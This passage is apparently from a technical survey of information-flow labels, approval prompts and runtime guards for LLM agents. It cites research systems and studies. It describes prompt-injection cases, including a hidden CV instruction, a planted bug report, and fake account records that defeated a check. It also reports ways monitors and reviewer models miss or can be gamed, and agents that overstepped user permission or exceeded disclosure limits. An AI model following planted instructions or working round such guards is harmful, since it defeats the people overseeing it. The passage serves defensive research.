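The layout of the team mattered because messages raise the label of every agent they pass through. With five agents and four sensitive calls, a team whose messages all passed through one coordinator lost about 5 percentage points more than a team whose agents could contact each other directly, and a ring lost about 3 points more. Larger teams lost less because each agent saw less of the task, but with direct contact, 20 agents have 190 links to monitor, compared with 10 for five agents.

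Giving the sensitive calls to a few specialised agents reduced the loss in every layout but never eliminated it, because the label has to follow a sensitive result into any later step that needs it. For the office, this would mean one agent for payroll and another for the website. The simulation used no language models, and a guard would not necessarily refuse a call under the higher label, so these figures are better for comparing layouts than for predicting how much work a firm would lose.

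### Dropping labels that do not matter

The remaining remedies try to determine which inputs an output depends on. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) does this by leaving documents out. Suppose a model answers a question using a trusted company document and an untrusted web page. The method checks how well the model predicts the same answer from the company document alone. If the prediction is almost as good, the model writes a new answer without the web page, and that answer is labeled "trusted".

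To save time, the method tries one set of documents for each possible label instead of every possible set. In tests with agent conversations, it gave a more permissive label in over 85% of cases than a method that asked the model to predict the label. Its search can miss the lowest suitable label, because adding a document sometimes makes a model's predictions worse. The new answer's label may then be stricter than necessary, but it is still justified, because the model wrote that answer without the documents whose labels the method dropped.

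Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, objected that this search could require 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels. Their system uses a screener to select the parts of the conversation that matter for the next step. It masks the rest so that the model can't use it, and joins only the labels of what remains. Before the office agent posts the menu, a good screener would mask the payroll records, and the website would be available again.

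Some steps do depend on untrusted data. In an example from the RTBAS paper, a user asks an agent to find a recipe for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy the ingredients. The shopping list has to come from a stranger's web page, so RTBAS asks the user to confirm the purchase.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy and reduced task completion by less than 2%. This is a much smaller loss than in the FIDES tests, but RTBAS can refer uncertain cases to the user. Masking also makes its errors fairly safe, because if the screener hides something useful, the answer gets worse but the hidden data doesn't leak. However, the screener has to read everything, including any planted text, so an attacker may be able to influence what it hides.

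Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model, and the other uses attention, the part of a model's computation that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Attention alone is an imperfect guide. In their measurements on runs by Claude, 44% of the attention scores for inputs that a tool call depended on were below 0.2, as were most of the scores for irrelevant inputs.

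### Measuring influence in bits

Štorek and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether an input matters with an amount. Their measure, geometric information flow (GIF), is based on small changes to the numbers that represent part of the input inside the model. If such changes barely affect the probabilities of the next token, little information is flowing from that part. If they affect them strongly, a lot is. The score is

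GIF = ½ [log(1 + τλ₁) + … + log(1 + τλₙ)]

where τ is the size of the changes and each λ is the sensitivity of the output to changes in one direction. If the output is sensitive in no direction, every λ is 0 and so is the score.

In one example, an agent screens job applicants and obeys a hidden instruction in one CV to recommend hiring at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the firm's own hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. A guard could therefore ignore the labels of parts with little influence and react to the hidden instruction.

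On three test suites, GIF distinguished runs with a violation from runs without one better than the attention scores from RTBAS did. For leaks of private data, its best average score was 0.75, against 0.57 for attention, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The tests did not measure how much blocked work GIF would restore.

Štorek and colleagues prove that the true flow of information does not exceed the GIF score, apart from an error that becomes negligible as the changes to the existing text shrink. The guarantee therefore covers tiny changes, but not replacing "approve" with "reject".

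This limitation matters most when the model is confident. Suppose an agent reads a health record and must say whether the employee is ill. If the only possible answers are "yes", with probability p, and "no", the sensitivity is proportional to p(1 − p). When p is 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.25, but when p is 0.999, it is only about 0.001. A small change to the record would hardly affect the confident answer, so GIF would measure almost no flow, although the answer depends entirely on the record.

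Xu and colleagues found that such cases are common. For one in five outputs of the model Qwen3-8B, all the alternatives together had a probability below 1%. When they set GIF's threshold to miss 5% of true flows overall, all its misses were in the fifth of outputs where the model was most confident, and it missed 27.4% of the true flows there.

Xu and colleagues' own tool, Sightline, again uses attention, because information can move from one token to another in a standard language model only through attention. Models also attend to tokens they don't use, so the team trained Sightline on labelled examples to recognise when attention reflects a true flow of information. They then set its threshold so that it would miss no more than a chosen share of true flows.

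In a test on 120 steps by a Qwen3-8B agent under attack, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of true flows, within the target of at most 5%. With the same target, the study's own versions of the RTBAS attention score and GIF each removed less than 16% of the unnecessary labels. A policy against acting on untrusted data blocked all 34 tool calls that would have carried out an attack, but 34 calls are too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent.

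Unlike RTBAS, Sightline drops a label without removing the data, so each miss leaves sensitive or untrusted data unmarked. Its miss rate is an average over calls like those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can look for calls unlike those. Even a low rate adds up in a long session. If each call had a 1% chance of dropping a secret's label and the misses were independent, the label would have an 18% chance of being dropped within 20 successive calls.

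## Declassification and other exceptions

Sightline and similar tools drop a label when the labelled data did not affect the output. But sometimes a firm wants to release a result that does depend on secret data. Its annual report may give the total wage bill, which is the sum of every salary in the payroll. The total is labelled {payroll}, however little it reveals about any one person, so the guard keeps it off the public website. To publish it, someone has to lower the label deliberately, which is called declassification. The counterpart for integrity is endorsement, a decision to treat untrusted data as trusted.

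Encryption and routine administration cause the same difficulty. If the firm encrypts its payroll so that an outside company can store a copy, the encrypted file still derives from the payroll, so the plain rule forbids sending it out. In 1981 the computer scientist John Rushby gave the example of a program that runs a shared printer. It has to read files at every level, so it runs at the highest one. The *-property then stops it from deleting the low-level files it has finished printing.

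### Trusted subjects and guards

Bell and LaPadula handled such cases by exempting trusted subjects from the *-property. But their model gives little guidance on which programs deserve that trust, as Landwehr pointed out in a 1981 survey of security models for the Naval Research Laboratory.

Ames and Oestreicher (1978), in *Design of a Message Processing System for a Multilevel Secure Environment*, describe how exceptions arose in SIGMA, a message system for a military command. SIGMA ran a separate process for each classification level. Suppose an officer searches a Secret file and wants to edit an Unclassified message it finds. The search runs at Secret, so it cannot pass even the message's identification number down to the process that does the editing. Under the strict rule, the officer has to read the number off the screen and retype it, which moves the same information down by hand.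 SIGMA instead transferred the number for the officer once he or she pressed a special key, and it limited each transfer to a small, fixed format.

A trusted process handled the larger exceptions. When a user wanted to lower the classification of a text, the process cleared the screen, showed the text 19 lines at a time for the user to confirm, and logged the change. When a user released a message, the process checked that the user had the authority to do so and was at an approved terminal.

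A guard is a computer that does similar work between networks. It connects a more secret network to a less secret one and checks whatever moves down. In the ACCAT Guard, an American design of the late 1970s, messages moved up freely, but an officer read each message before it moved down. The ordinary rules therefore handled upward messages, while the riskier downward messages depended on trusted software and the officer.

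Landwehr concluded that builders who used the Bell–LaPadula model had to either obey it and severely restrict what users could do, or rely heavily on trusted processes. In 1984 Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean added that relying on trusted processes obscures a system's real policy, which consists of the model's rules plus whatever those processes do, because the model doesn't describe what they do. Their own model for military message systems made the exceptions part of the policy. Only a user in the role of downgrader could lower a label, and only with an explicit command. The equivalent for the office agent would be a separate "downgrade" request that names the document and its new label. The agent could propose the request, but only a member of staff could carry it out.

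### System Z

McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, showed how much depends on the rules for changing labels. McLean imagined a computer, System Z, that does the following whenever a subject asks for any access to any object:

1. It lowers every subject and every object to the lowest level.
2. It adds the permission to the table of permissions.
3. It grants the access.

System Z satisfies the Bell–LaPadula definition of a secure system, because no access can break the rules for reading and writing once all labels are equal. If the office agent asked System Z for the payroll, the payroll would become public like the website, and the agent could copy the payroll to the website without breaking a rule.

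Some readers replied that the model implicitly includes a tranquility principle, which forbids changing the level of an object in use. McLean answered that the principle does not appear in the 1976 version of the model and that one of the model's rules violates it. A model that always followed the principle would also be "too confining to be practical."

McLean's remedy was to restrict changes between states as well as the states themselves. An action may grant access or change a label, but not both at once, and a changed label may not leave anyone with access that breaks the rules. System Z fails this test because it does both at once. McLean was still not satisfied, because a system could lower the payroll file's label while nobody had the file open, then let the agent read it. Someone has to decide who may lower a label and for what reason, and the ordering of the labels does not help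 with that decision.

McLean also observed that lowering a program's level is dangerous if the program remembers what it read at the higher level. An agent's conversation retains what the agent has read, so a firm that lowers a session's label must also clear the conversation. An agent that can edit its own permission settings has the same flaw as System Z, because it can permit any action just before taking it.

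### What, who, where and when

In *Declassification: Dimensions and Principles* (2009), Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands surveyed the many proposed rules for declassification and sorted them by the aspect of a release that each one controls.

| Dimension | What the rule controls | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| What | which information leaves | It may publish the total wage bill but no single salary. |
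| Who | who decides on the release | Only the head of payroll may approve it. |
| Where | the point in the system where the release happens | Salary data may leave only through the tool that files the tax return. |
| When | the time or condition | It may publish the accounts only after the auditors sign them. |

A declassification rule that covers one dimension, such as what may be released, can leave a gap in another, such as when. Suppose an agent may publish any wage total. It publishes the total for all 40 employees, $2,000,000, and then the total for everyone except Anna, $1,948,000. Both are permitted, but anyone who subtracts them learns that Anna earns $52,000. A limit on when the agent may publish, such as one total a year, would close this gap.

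Sabelfeld and Sands also proposed that a permitted release should never hide a forbidden one. For example, if the firm approves the release of the wage bill in an email, that approval should not cover a sick note attached to the same email.

### Robust declassification

In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification, a rule that attackers must not be able to influence what a system releases. More exactly, an attacker who can tamper with the system's untrusted inputs should learn no more than one who only watches.

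Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies this rule to an agent that posts messages in Teams, a workplace chat program. Let R be the people who may read the content and M the members of the channel. Before the agent posts, a policy program works through three cases:

1. If everything in the agent's context is trusted, it allows the message.
2. Otherwise, if M ⊆ R, it allows the message, because every member may already read the content.
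3. Otherwise, it asks the user and lists the members who would gain access.

Suppose only Alex and Priya may read some sales figures, and Marco is in the channel where they would be posted. If the agent has read an email from a stranger, the program asks Alex before posting the figures. An instruction planted in the email therefore cannot cause the release without Alex's agreement.

The first case protects against attackers but not against the agent's mistakes. If the office agent has read only the firm's trusted payroll records and then posts the salaries in the wrong channel, the program allows the message without asking anyone. Meta's Rule of Two has the same gap. A stricter policy would drop the first case and ask whenever M contains someone outside R, but users would see more prompts.

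### Forcing data through a checker

A firm may also want secret data to leave only through a checking program. A lattice cannot enforce this, because if data may flow from the secret level to the checker and from the checker to the outside, transitivity also permits it to flow directly from the secret level to the outside. An intransitive policy can permit the first two flows and forbid the direct one.

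In 1985 Earl Boebert and Richard Kain described a simple way to enforce such a route. The system gives each kind of data a type and keeps a table of which programs may read and write each type. Their example was a program that adds security markings to documents before they reach the printer. The office could use the same method to publish its wage bill:

| Program | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
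| Office agent | payroll records | drafts |
| Checker | drafts | cleared text |
| Website tool | cleared text | public website |

Payroll data can reach the website only through the checker, because nothing else can write cleared text. The checker might accept a single number above $1,000,000 and reject everything else. It is much smaller than the agent and contains no language model, so the firm can examine it thoroughly.

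Rushby defined intransitive policies precisely in 1992, building on earlier work by others. Testing whether a run of the office system obeys the policy means deleting every payroll action that has no checker action after it, then running the system again. The run passes if the website shows exactly what it did before, because the deleted actions then had no effect on it. A system is secure if every possible run passes.

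A checker that approves every draft unread would also satisfy the definition. The definition guarantees that nothing bypasses the checker, so the firm knows which program it has to trust, but it doesn't guarantee that the program checks drafts well.

### How well people check agents' requests

For most agents, the checker is a person who clicks "approve". For example, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

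If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%, so these rates do not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring.

Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. Their attention also declined over time: they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

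Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people refused. Requiring approval from both people and auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, and 110 would still have got through.

Testers may be less careful with a research company's files than with their own, so the study probably understates how much owners would catch. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Still, a large gap remains even if owners are three times as careful as the testers. Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

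People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. They may reject many plans because they want a different approach, not because they see a danger, but they have probably read the plans either way.

Many users also make exceptions permanent. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

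A model that replaces the human reviewer also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but overestimated what the user had approved. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

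### Prudentia: planning to need fewer approvals

If people tire of prompts, they may give better answers to an agent that prompts them less often. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built such an agent, Prudentia, by extending FIDES, which hides untrusted data in variables. FIDES does not give its planning model the rules it enforces, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily and have its next action blocked by the guard. Prudentia gives the model the rules and the current label. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards.

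Prudentia can also ask the user for an endorsement. Suppose an email lists ten jobs that each need a tool only a trusted session may use. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, the session becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the session stays trusted and the agent can do all ten jobs after one prompt. When the agent only needs to read the email and report back, it can skip the endorsement because no restricted call will follow.

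Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification. Whether the agent may reveal a private fact depends on who will receive it and why, so they thought it better to ask about each call than to declassify the fact for every purpose.

They measured autonomy in two ways. Let v be the number of tool calls in a run that break the policy and so need a person's approval.

- The approval load is the sum of v over all the tasks that the agent completes.
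- TCR@k, the task completion rate at k, is the share of tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k.

These measures correct an unfair comparison in earlier studies, which compared guarded agents that could not ask for approval with unguarded agents that did not need it. In practice, an agent without labels often has to ask before every action with consequences. The table compares four designs on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using GPT-5 and averaging five runs. The last three columns give the percentage of tasks completed.

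| Design | Approval load | No approvals | At most one per task | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential call | 52.0 | 35.1 | 63.2 | 72.3 |
| One label for the conversation | 40.4 | 43.4 | 66.2 | 72.3 |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1 | 72.7 | 78.9 |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The single label halved task completion in the tests by Costa and colleagues, but here an agent with a single label completes as many tasks as the agent without labels. It also needs fewer approvals. Prudentia needs about one for every 11 tasks it completes, and FIDES needs about one for every two.

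The advantage depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, FIDES completed 50.3% of tasks without approval and Prudentia 42.5%. Prudentia also had a higher approval load, 23.8 against 7.8. Part of that difference arises because the measure ignores failed tasks, which favours a design that fails the tasks that need approval. But Prudentia's lower completion rate without approval suggests that GPT-4o also planned poorly. The extra planning roughly doubled the cost of a task with that model.

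On WASP, a test suite for agents that use a web browser, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The user's tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a user would grant every approval needed for a harmless task and stop every harmful action during an attack. In Anthropic's experiment, fewer than one tester in seven stopped the harmful command. Endorsement makes such an error more serious, because if a user endorses an email without noticing a planted eleventh job, the agent can do that job without asking again. With separate approvals, the planted job would at least have its own prompt. But users may pay more attention to one important question than to the last of eleven similar ones. Testing this would require real users and planted emails.

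### Approvals in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft includes a version of FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature for the Python language. Developers label the data that each tool returns and specify which labels each sink accepts. They can then choose what happens when a call breaks a rule:

- The framework refuses the call. This is the default.
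- It asks the user, who can allow the call anyway.
- It tracks the labels but blocks nothing, so that developers can see what the rules would do.

Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on a public site. An attacker plants a report with instructions to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The framework lets the agent read the file, but this raises the session's label to private, and the comment tool accepts only public data. If the developer has turned on approvals, the user sees a prompt with the name of the tool and the label that caused the problem. The framework also logs the event.

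The framework will reliably show this prompt, because ordinary code compares the labels. But if the user is on the sixtieth prompt of the day and clicks "approve", the passwords become public. For a leak this serious, the default refusal is better.

Microsoft acknowledges that its approvals are coarse. The prompt covers only the blocked call and does not fully explain why approval is needed. The Teams policy's prompt is more helpful because it lists the people who would gain access, and a user can judge that list more easily than the word "private".

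The default labels create another exception, which nobody has to approve. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its output as untrusted but public. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, which is true for integrity, but for confidentiality the default fails open. If the firm forgot to label the payroll tool, the confidentiality check would let the salaries through, and only a rule against untrusted data could stop them.

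### Limiting the exceptions

SIGMA's designers did not try to eliminate the flow of message numbers from Secret to Unclassified. They restricted its size. In general, if each exception can release at most b bits and a session may make at most k exceptions, then together they release at most

k × b bits

apart from anything that their timing reveals. Both numbers matter. A yes-or-no answer releases only one bit, but 20 of them can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to identify any salary below a million dollars exactly. With a quota of three answers, the agent could reveal only which eighth of the range the salary is in.

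In the 1990s the Naval Research Laboratory also designed a device to limit leaks through timing. The device, called the Pump, moves messages from a less secret network to a more secret one. The sender needs acknowledgements from the more secret network, and a malicious program there could leak information by delaying some of them. The Pump sends acknowledgements at partly random intervals to keep the rate of such leaks low.

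Prudentia's results suggest that a quota on approvals need not greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. With at most one approval per task, it completed 79.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, against 80.0% with no limit. Even the agent without labels completed 63.2% with at most one approval, against a maximum of 72.3%. A firm could therefore allow one exception per task and treat a second request as a sign that something is wrong. But these figures measure only lost work, not how many attacks a quota would stop, and one approval is enough to publish a payroll.

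Auto mode in Claude Code instead limits refusals. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to asking the user. This stops an agent from trying variations forever, but it guarantees little. If the reviewing model had a 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, and the misses were independent, an agent that tried three would have a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting at least one through. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that has blocked one version of an action is likely to block the next. The fallback is also weak, because the user may already have stopped reading prompts.

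A system can also limit an exception to one use, as *Agenra* does with its permits, so that a mistaken approval covers only one call. However, single-use approvals produce more prompts, and in Anthropic's experiment people became less careful as the prompts accumulated.

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, take the opposite approach. Their system, GAAP, asks the user whether a specific recipient may have a specific item of data, and stores the answer for later tasks. If a user lets an airline have a passport number, for example, the agent can check in for later flights without asking again. In the office example, permission to send salaries to the accountant would not cover sick notes, whereas ConLeash's single taint mark can't distinguish between the two.

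GAAP also records what each recipient has received. If the agent later fetches a booking confirmation from the airline and tries to email it to a friend, GAAP treats the confirmation as if it may contain the passport number and asks the user whether the friend may receive that number. In tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose private data without permission and reduced task completion by at most 10%. But a stored permission stays in force until the user changes it, and it covers later disclosures made for any reason. GAAP also can't check whether the user thought carefully before giving permission.

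A firm can also separate exceptions from ordinary actions. It can give them their own allowance, as RATION does for each quantity it tracks, and permit, for example, two releases of payroll data a month and none of health records. It can also give the power to make exceptions to a different login. If only the checker's account can write to the website, a hijacked agent cannot skip the checker, however many approvals it collects.

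Anthropic's "hard denies" work similarly. The reviewing model in auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so the agent cannot obtain the exception through one more prompt in a long series.

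## Rules that depend on order, purpose or other runs

Many office rules permit one action only after another. The office agent may delete old backups only after it has made a new one. It may pay an invoice only after a second member of staff approves it, as under Clark and Wilson's separation of duty. These enabling rules are not monotone, because taking one action can make a forbidden one permissible, so neither a ceiling nor a list of forbidden sets can express them.

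Other rules depend on order. The agent can safely post the lunch menu before it reads the payroll, but not afterwards. Both orders contain the same two actions, so a rule based only on the set of actions must permit both or forbid both.

A budget in which some actions subtract points comes closer. If each new backup offsets one deletion and the guard checks the total after every action, the agent has to make a backup before it can delete one. But the total does not record what the agent backed up, so the agent could make three new copies of the lunch menu and then delete three copies of the payroll.

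### What a guard can enforce by watching

A guard can enforce both kinds of rule if it remembers the right facts about the session. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), represents such a guard as an automaton, a machine that is always in some state and may change state after each action. His simplest example has two states and stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The office needs one automaton for the payroll and another for backups:

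| Current state | What the guard refuses | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll not read | nothing | reading the payroll |
| Payroll read | posting to the public website | nothing |
| No new backup | deleting backups | making a backup |
| New backup exists | nothing | deleting a backup |

The payroll automaton only removes options, so a session label can enforce the same rule. The backup automaton also restores an option, which a label that only rises cannot do.

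Schneider also proved a limit on guards that watch a program's actions and stop it before it breaks a rule. They can enforce a rule only if it meets three conditions:

- The rule judges each run on its own, without reference to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules like this are called safety properties, but a duty to do something eventually is not one. If the agent must tell everyone after it moves a meeting, it hasn't definitely broken the rule while the session continues, because it could still send the message. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A guard can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

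A guard can enforce a deadline for sending a message if the deadline is counted in actions, because it can refuse every other action until the agent sends the message. Refusing actions can't enforce a deadline in seconds, because time keeps passing. A guard that can take actions could also send the message itself.

### Tests of guards with a memory

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a guard of this kind called ContrAgent. One of its rules requires approval before any refund and limits each refund to $42, so ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund even if the agent has approval. If the agent hasn't fulfilled a duty by the end of the session, such as sending a confirmation after a refund, ContrAgent reminds it and records a failure if the agent still does nothing.

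Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, each with a written procedure that permits some tasks and forbids others. The table gives average percentages for agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 32 |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| Second model checks each call | 24 | 98 |
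| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

ContrAgent blocked almost all the forbidden tasks with hardly any loss of useful work. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the written procedure blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, but ContrAgent still blocked 98%. SOPBench states its procedures as explicit conditions, which a program can easily turn into rules, so a firm with vaguer procedures should expect worse results.

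*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks each tool call while the model is still choosing it. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera, and an agent with a different safeguard opened her order before confirming who she was. Agent-C lets an agent open an order only if an earlier identity check succeeded and the customer it identified owns the order.

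Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% is unsurprising, because Agent-C enforces those same rules. The share of tasks completed within the rules is more informative, and it also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. When Agent-C refuses a call, the model can try the missing step first, so an enabling rule can guide the agent as well as block it.

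### Matching an approval to the right item

An enabling rule is only useful if the earlier step concerned the same item as the later one. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. The agent estimates how the camera moved, uses the estimate to find moving objects, and then checks the format of the finished result. Nobody checks the estimate itself, so the car might treat a pedestrian as part of the background. A rule that required only "a check" would accept this run because the agent checked the format.

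The guard VIGIL can require an agent to check an item before using that same item. On 152 recorded runs, it detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The office's approvals should also apply to specific items. Approval to pay one invoice should name the invoice, the recipient and the amount, and should probably expire.

The guard also needs a trustworthy record of earlier steps. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded banking tasks from AgentDojo. In two of them, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and makes a transfer that looks ordinary. The money goes to a known supplier in the harmless run and to an account named only in an attacker's email in the other.

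A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of the successful attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless runs. When the rule instead flagged only transfers to recipients missing from earlier account records, it caught 70% of the attacks and flagged 24% of harmless runs. But an attacker could plant a line formatted like an account record, which defeated the check in 94% of the runs it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by accepting only recipients returned by a lookup that the agent made. The fix stopped every planted line they tried without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

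They also tested general rules that required approval before any risky action. These flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. AgentDojo is a poor test of approvals, though, because the user sends only one message, at the start. Nobody can approve anything, so the rules flag every risky action. In 52.5% of the recorded runs in τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations, users gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. Enabling rules would be easier to evaluate there, but τ-bench contains no labelled attacks.

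### The calendar assistant

Some rules are about why an agent does something, and a record of one session may not be enough to enforce them. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of an assistant that arranges a team meeting. It may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose slots 10 and 11 are free and another slot is taken. The assistant offers slot 10 if the taken slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if it holds a confidential job interview.

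Neither message mentions the interview, and both offer a slot that is free. But the two runs offer different slots, which could leak the reason to a colleague who knows the assistant's habits.

Pandey and colleagues therefore define the rule by comparing runs. For a run t, let low(t) be the request and other ordinary inputs, hi(t) the sensitive context, and obs(t) what the agent discloses. D picks out the part of the context that the purpose allows the agent to use, which here is whether each slot is free. The function α picks out the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered but not the greeting. An agent obeys the rule if, for every two of its possible runs t and t′:

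if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

If the request and the free slots are the same, the offer must be the same. The assistant breaks this rule because its offer changes with the reason.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a rule about a whole set of runs. Examples include noninterference and a limit on a system's average response time over all runs, where one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast. "Do not write to the network after reading a file" is an ordinary property, because each run can be checked on its own.

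### Why one run is not enough

Pandey and colleagues prove that a guard that judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations of the purpose rule. An agent with only one possible run obeys the rule whatever that run contains, because the definition compares the run with itself and the two disclosures are the same. Any alarm about a single run would therefore be false for a harmless agent that can produce only that run, such as one that always offers slot 11.

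The proof doesn't depend on how the guard decides, so it holds however capable the model is. It assumes that the agent has some choice about what to disclose. If the assistant's only tool always offered the earliest free slot, the reason could not affect the offer and there would be nothing to detect.

The requirement of no false alarms is also demanding, because it covers every agent that could have produced the run. Many real leaks are easier to spot. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that the best possible accuracy of a single-run guard rises as leaking and harmless runs become easier to tell apart.

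A language model may offer different slots by chance, so a difference between two runs does not prove that the offers depend on the reason. An auditor has to repeat both situations many times and test for that dependence, which gives statistical evidence but never certainty.

### Judges, guardrails and live agents

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges on ten versions of the calendar example, running each version three times. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three of the 30 leaking trials, but also in one of 30 trials where nothing leaked. All nine blocked an openly forbidden email every time, so they were not approving everything.

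When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17. This illustrates the theorem more than it tests the models, since the single runs contained nothing to find. Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models flag harmless pairs of runs.

They then examined the published designs of six guardrails, including RTBAS and FIDES, against eight kinds of failure. Approval for each tool covered none, RTBAS covered three, and FIDES seven. None of the six covered the purpose rule, because none compares runs. They read each design generously and did not test the software, which could do worse.

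These results show that guards would miss such a leak, but not that agents often leak this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak the reason in any of 80 trials. The first analysis had reported a leak, but Pandey and colleagues found that the agent had offered the same slots in both situations and that their program had counted a word that happened to differ. Anyone comparing runs has to choose α carefully to avoid this kind of mistake.

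In a separate experiment, a live agent did break a rule, but one that a single-run guard can enforce. The user had agreed to let the agent disclose a limited amount of information from a calendar. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but together they could exceed the limit. An agent using Qwen3-30B exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs, while a second agent, using Gemma-4, never did. With a guard that checked whether each action suited the task, the Qwen agent still exceeded the limit in 20 runs. A composition-aware guard, which in effect enforced a numerical budget by tracking the total disclosed, reduced this to zero and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

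### Accepting false alarms, or hiding the reason

The theorem doesn't rule out guards that also block some harmless actions. For example, a guard could block every message to colleagues once the assistant has read the reasons for the user's appointments. This would stop all leaks of this kind, but it would also block most harmless offers of a meeting time. Label creep causes the same over-restriction. Schneider noted in 2000 that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the one the designer wanted, but may forbid acceptable runs.

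The firm could instead audit the assistant before using it, by changing the reasons in a test calendar and comparing the offers. It could also compare runs during real work, but this would require running the assistant at least twice for each request.

Prevention is simpler when the agent doesn't need the sensitive information. If the firm gives the assistant a calendar that shows only free and busy times, its offers can't depend on why someone is busy. An ordinary ceiling can enforce this by permitting the session to read availability but not appointment details. But then the assistant can't use those details helpfully either, for example to avoid booking a team meeting straight after a funeral.
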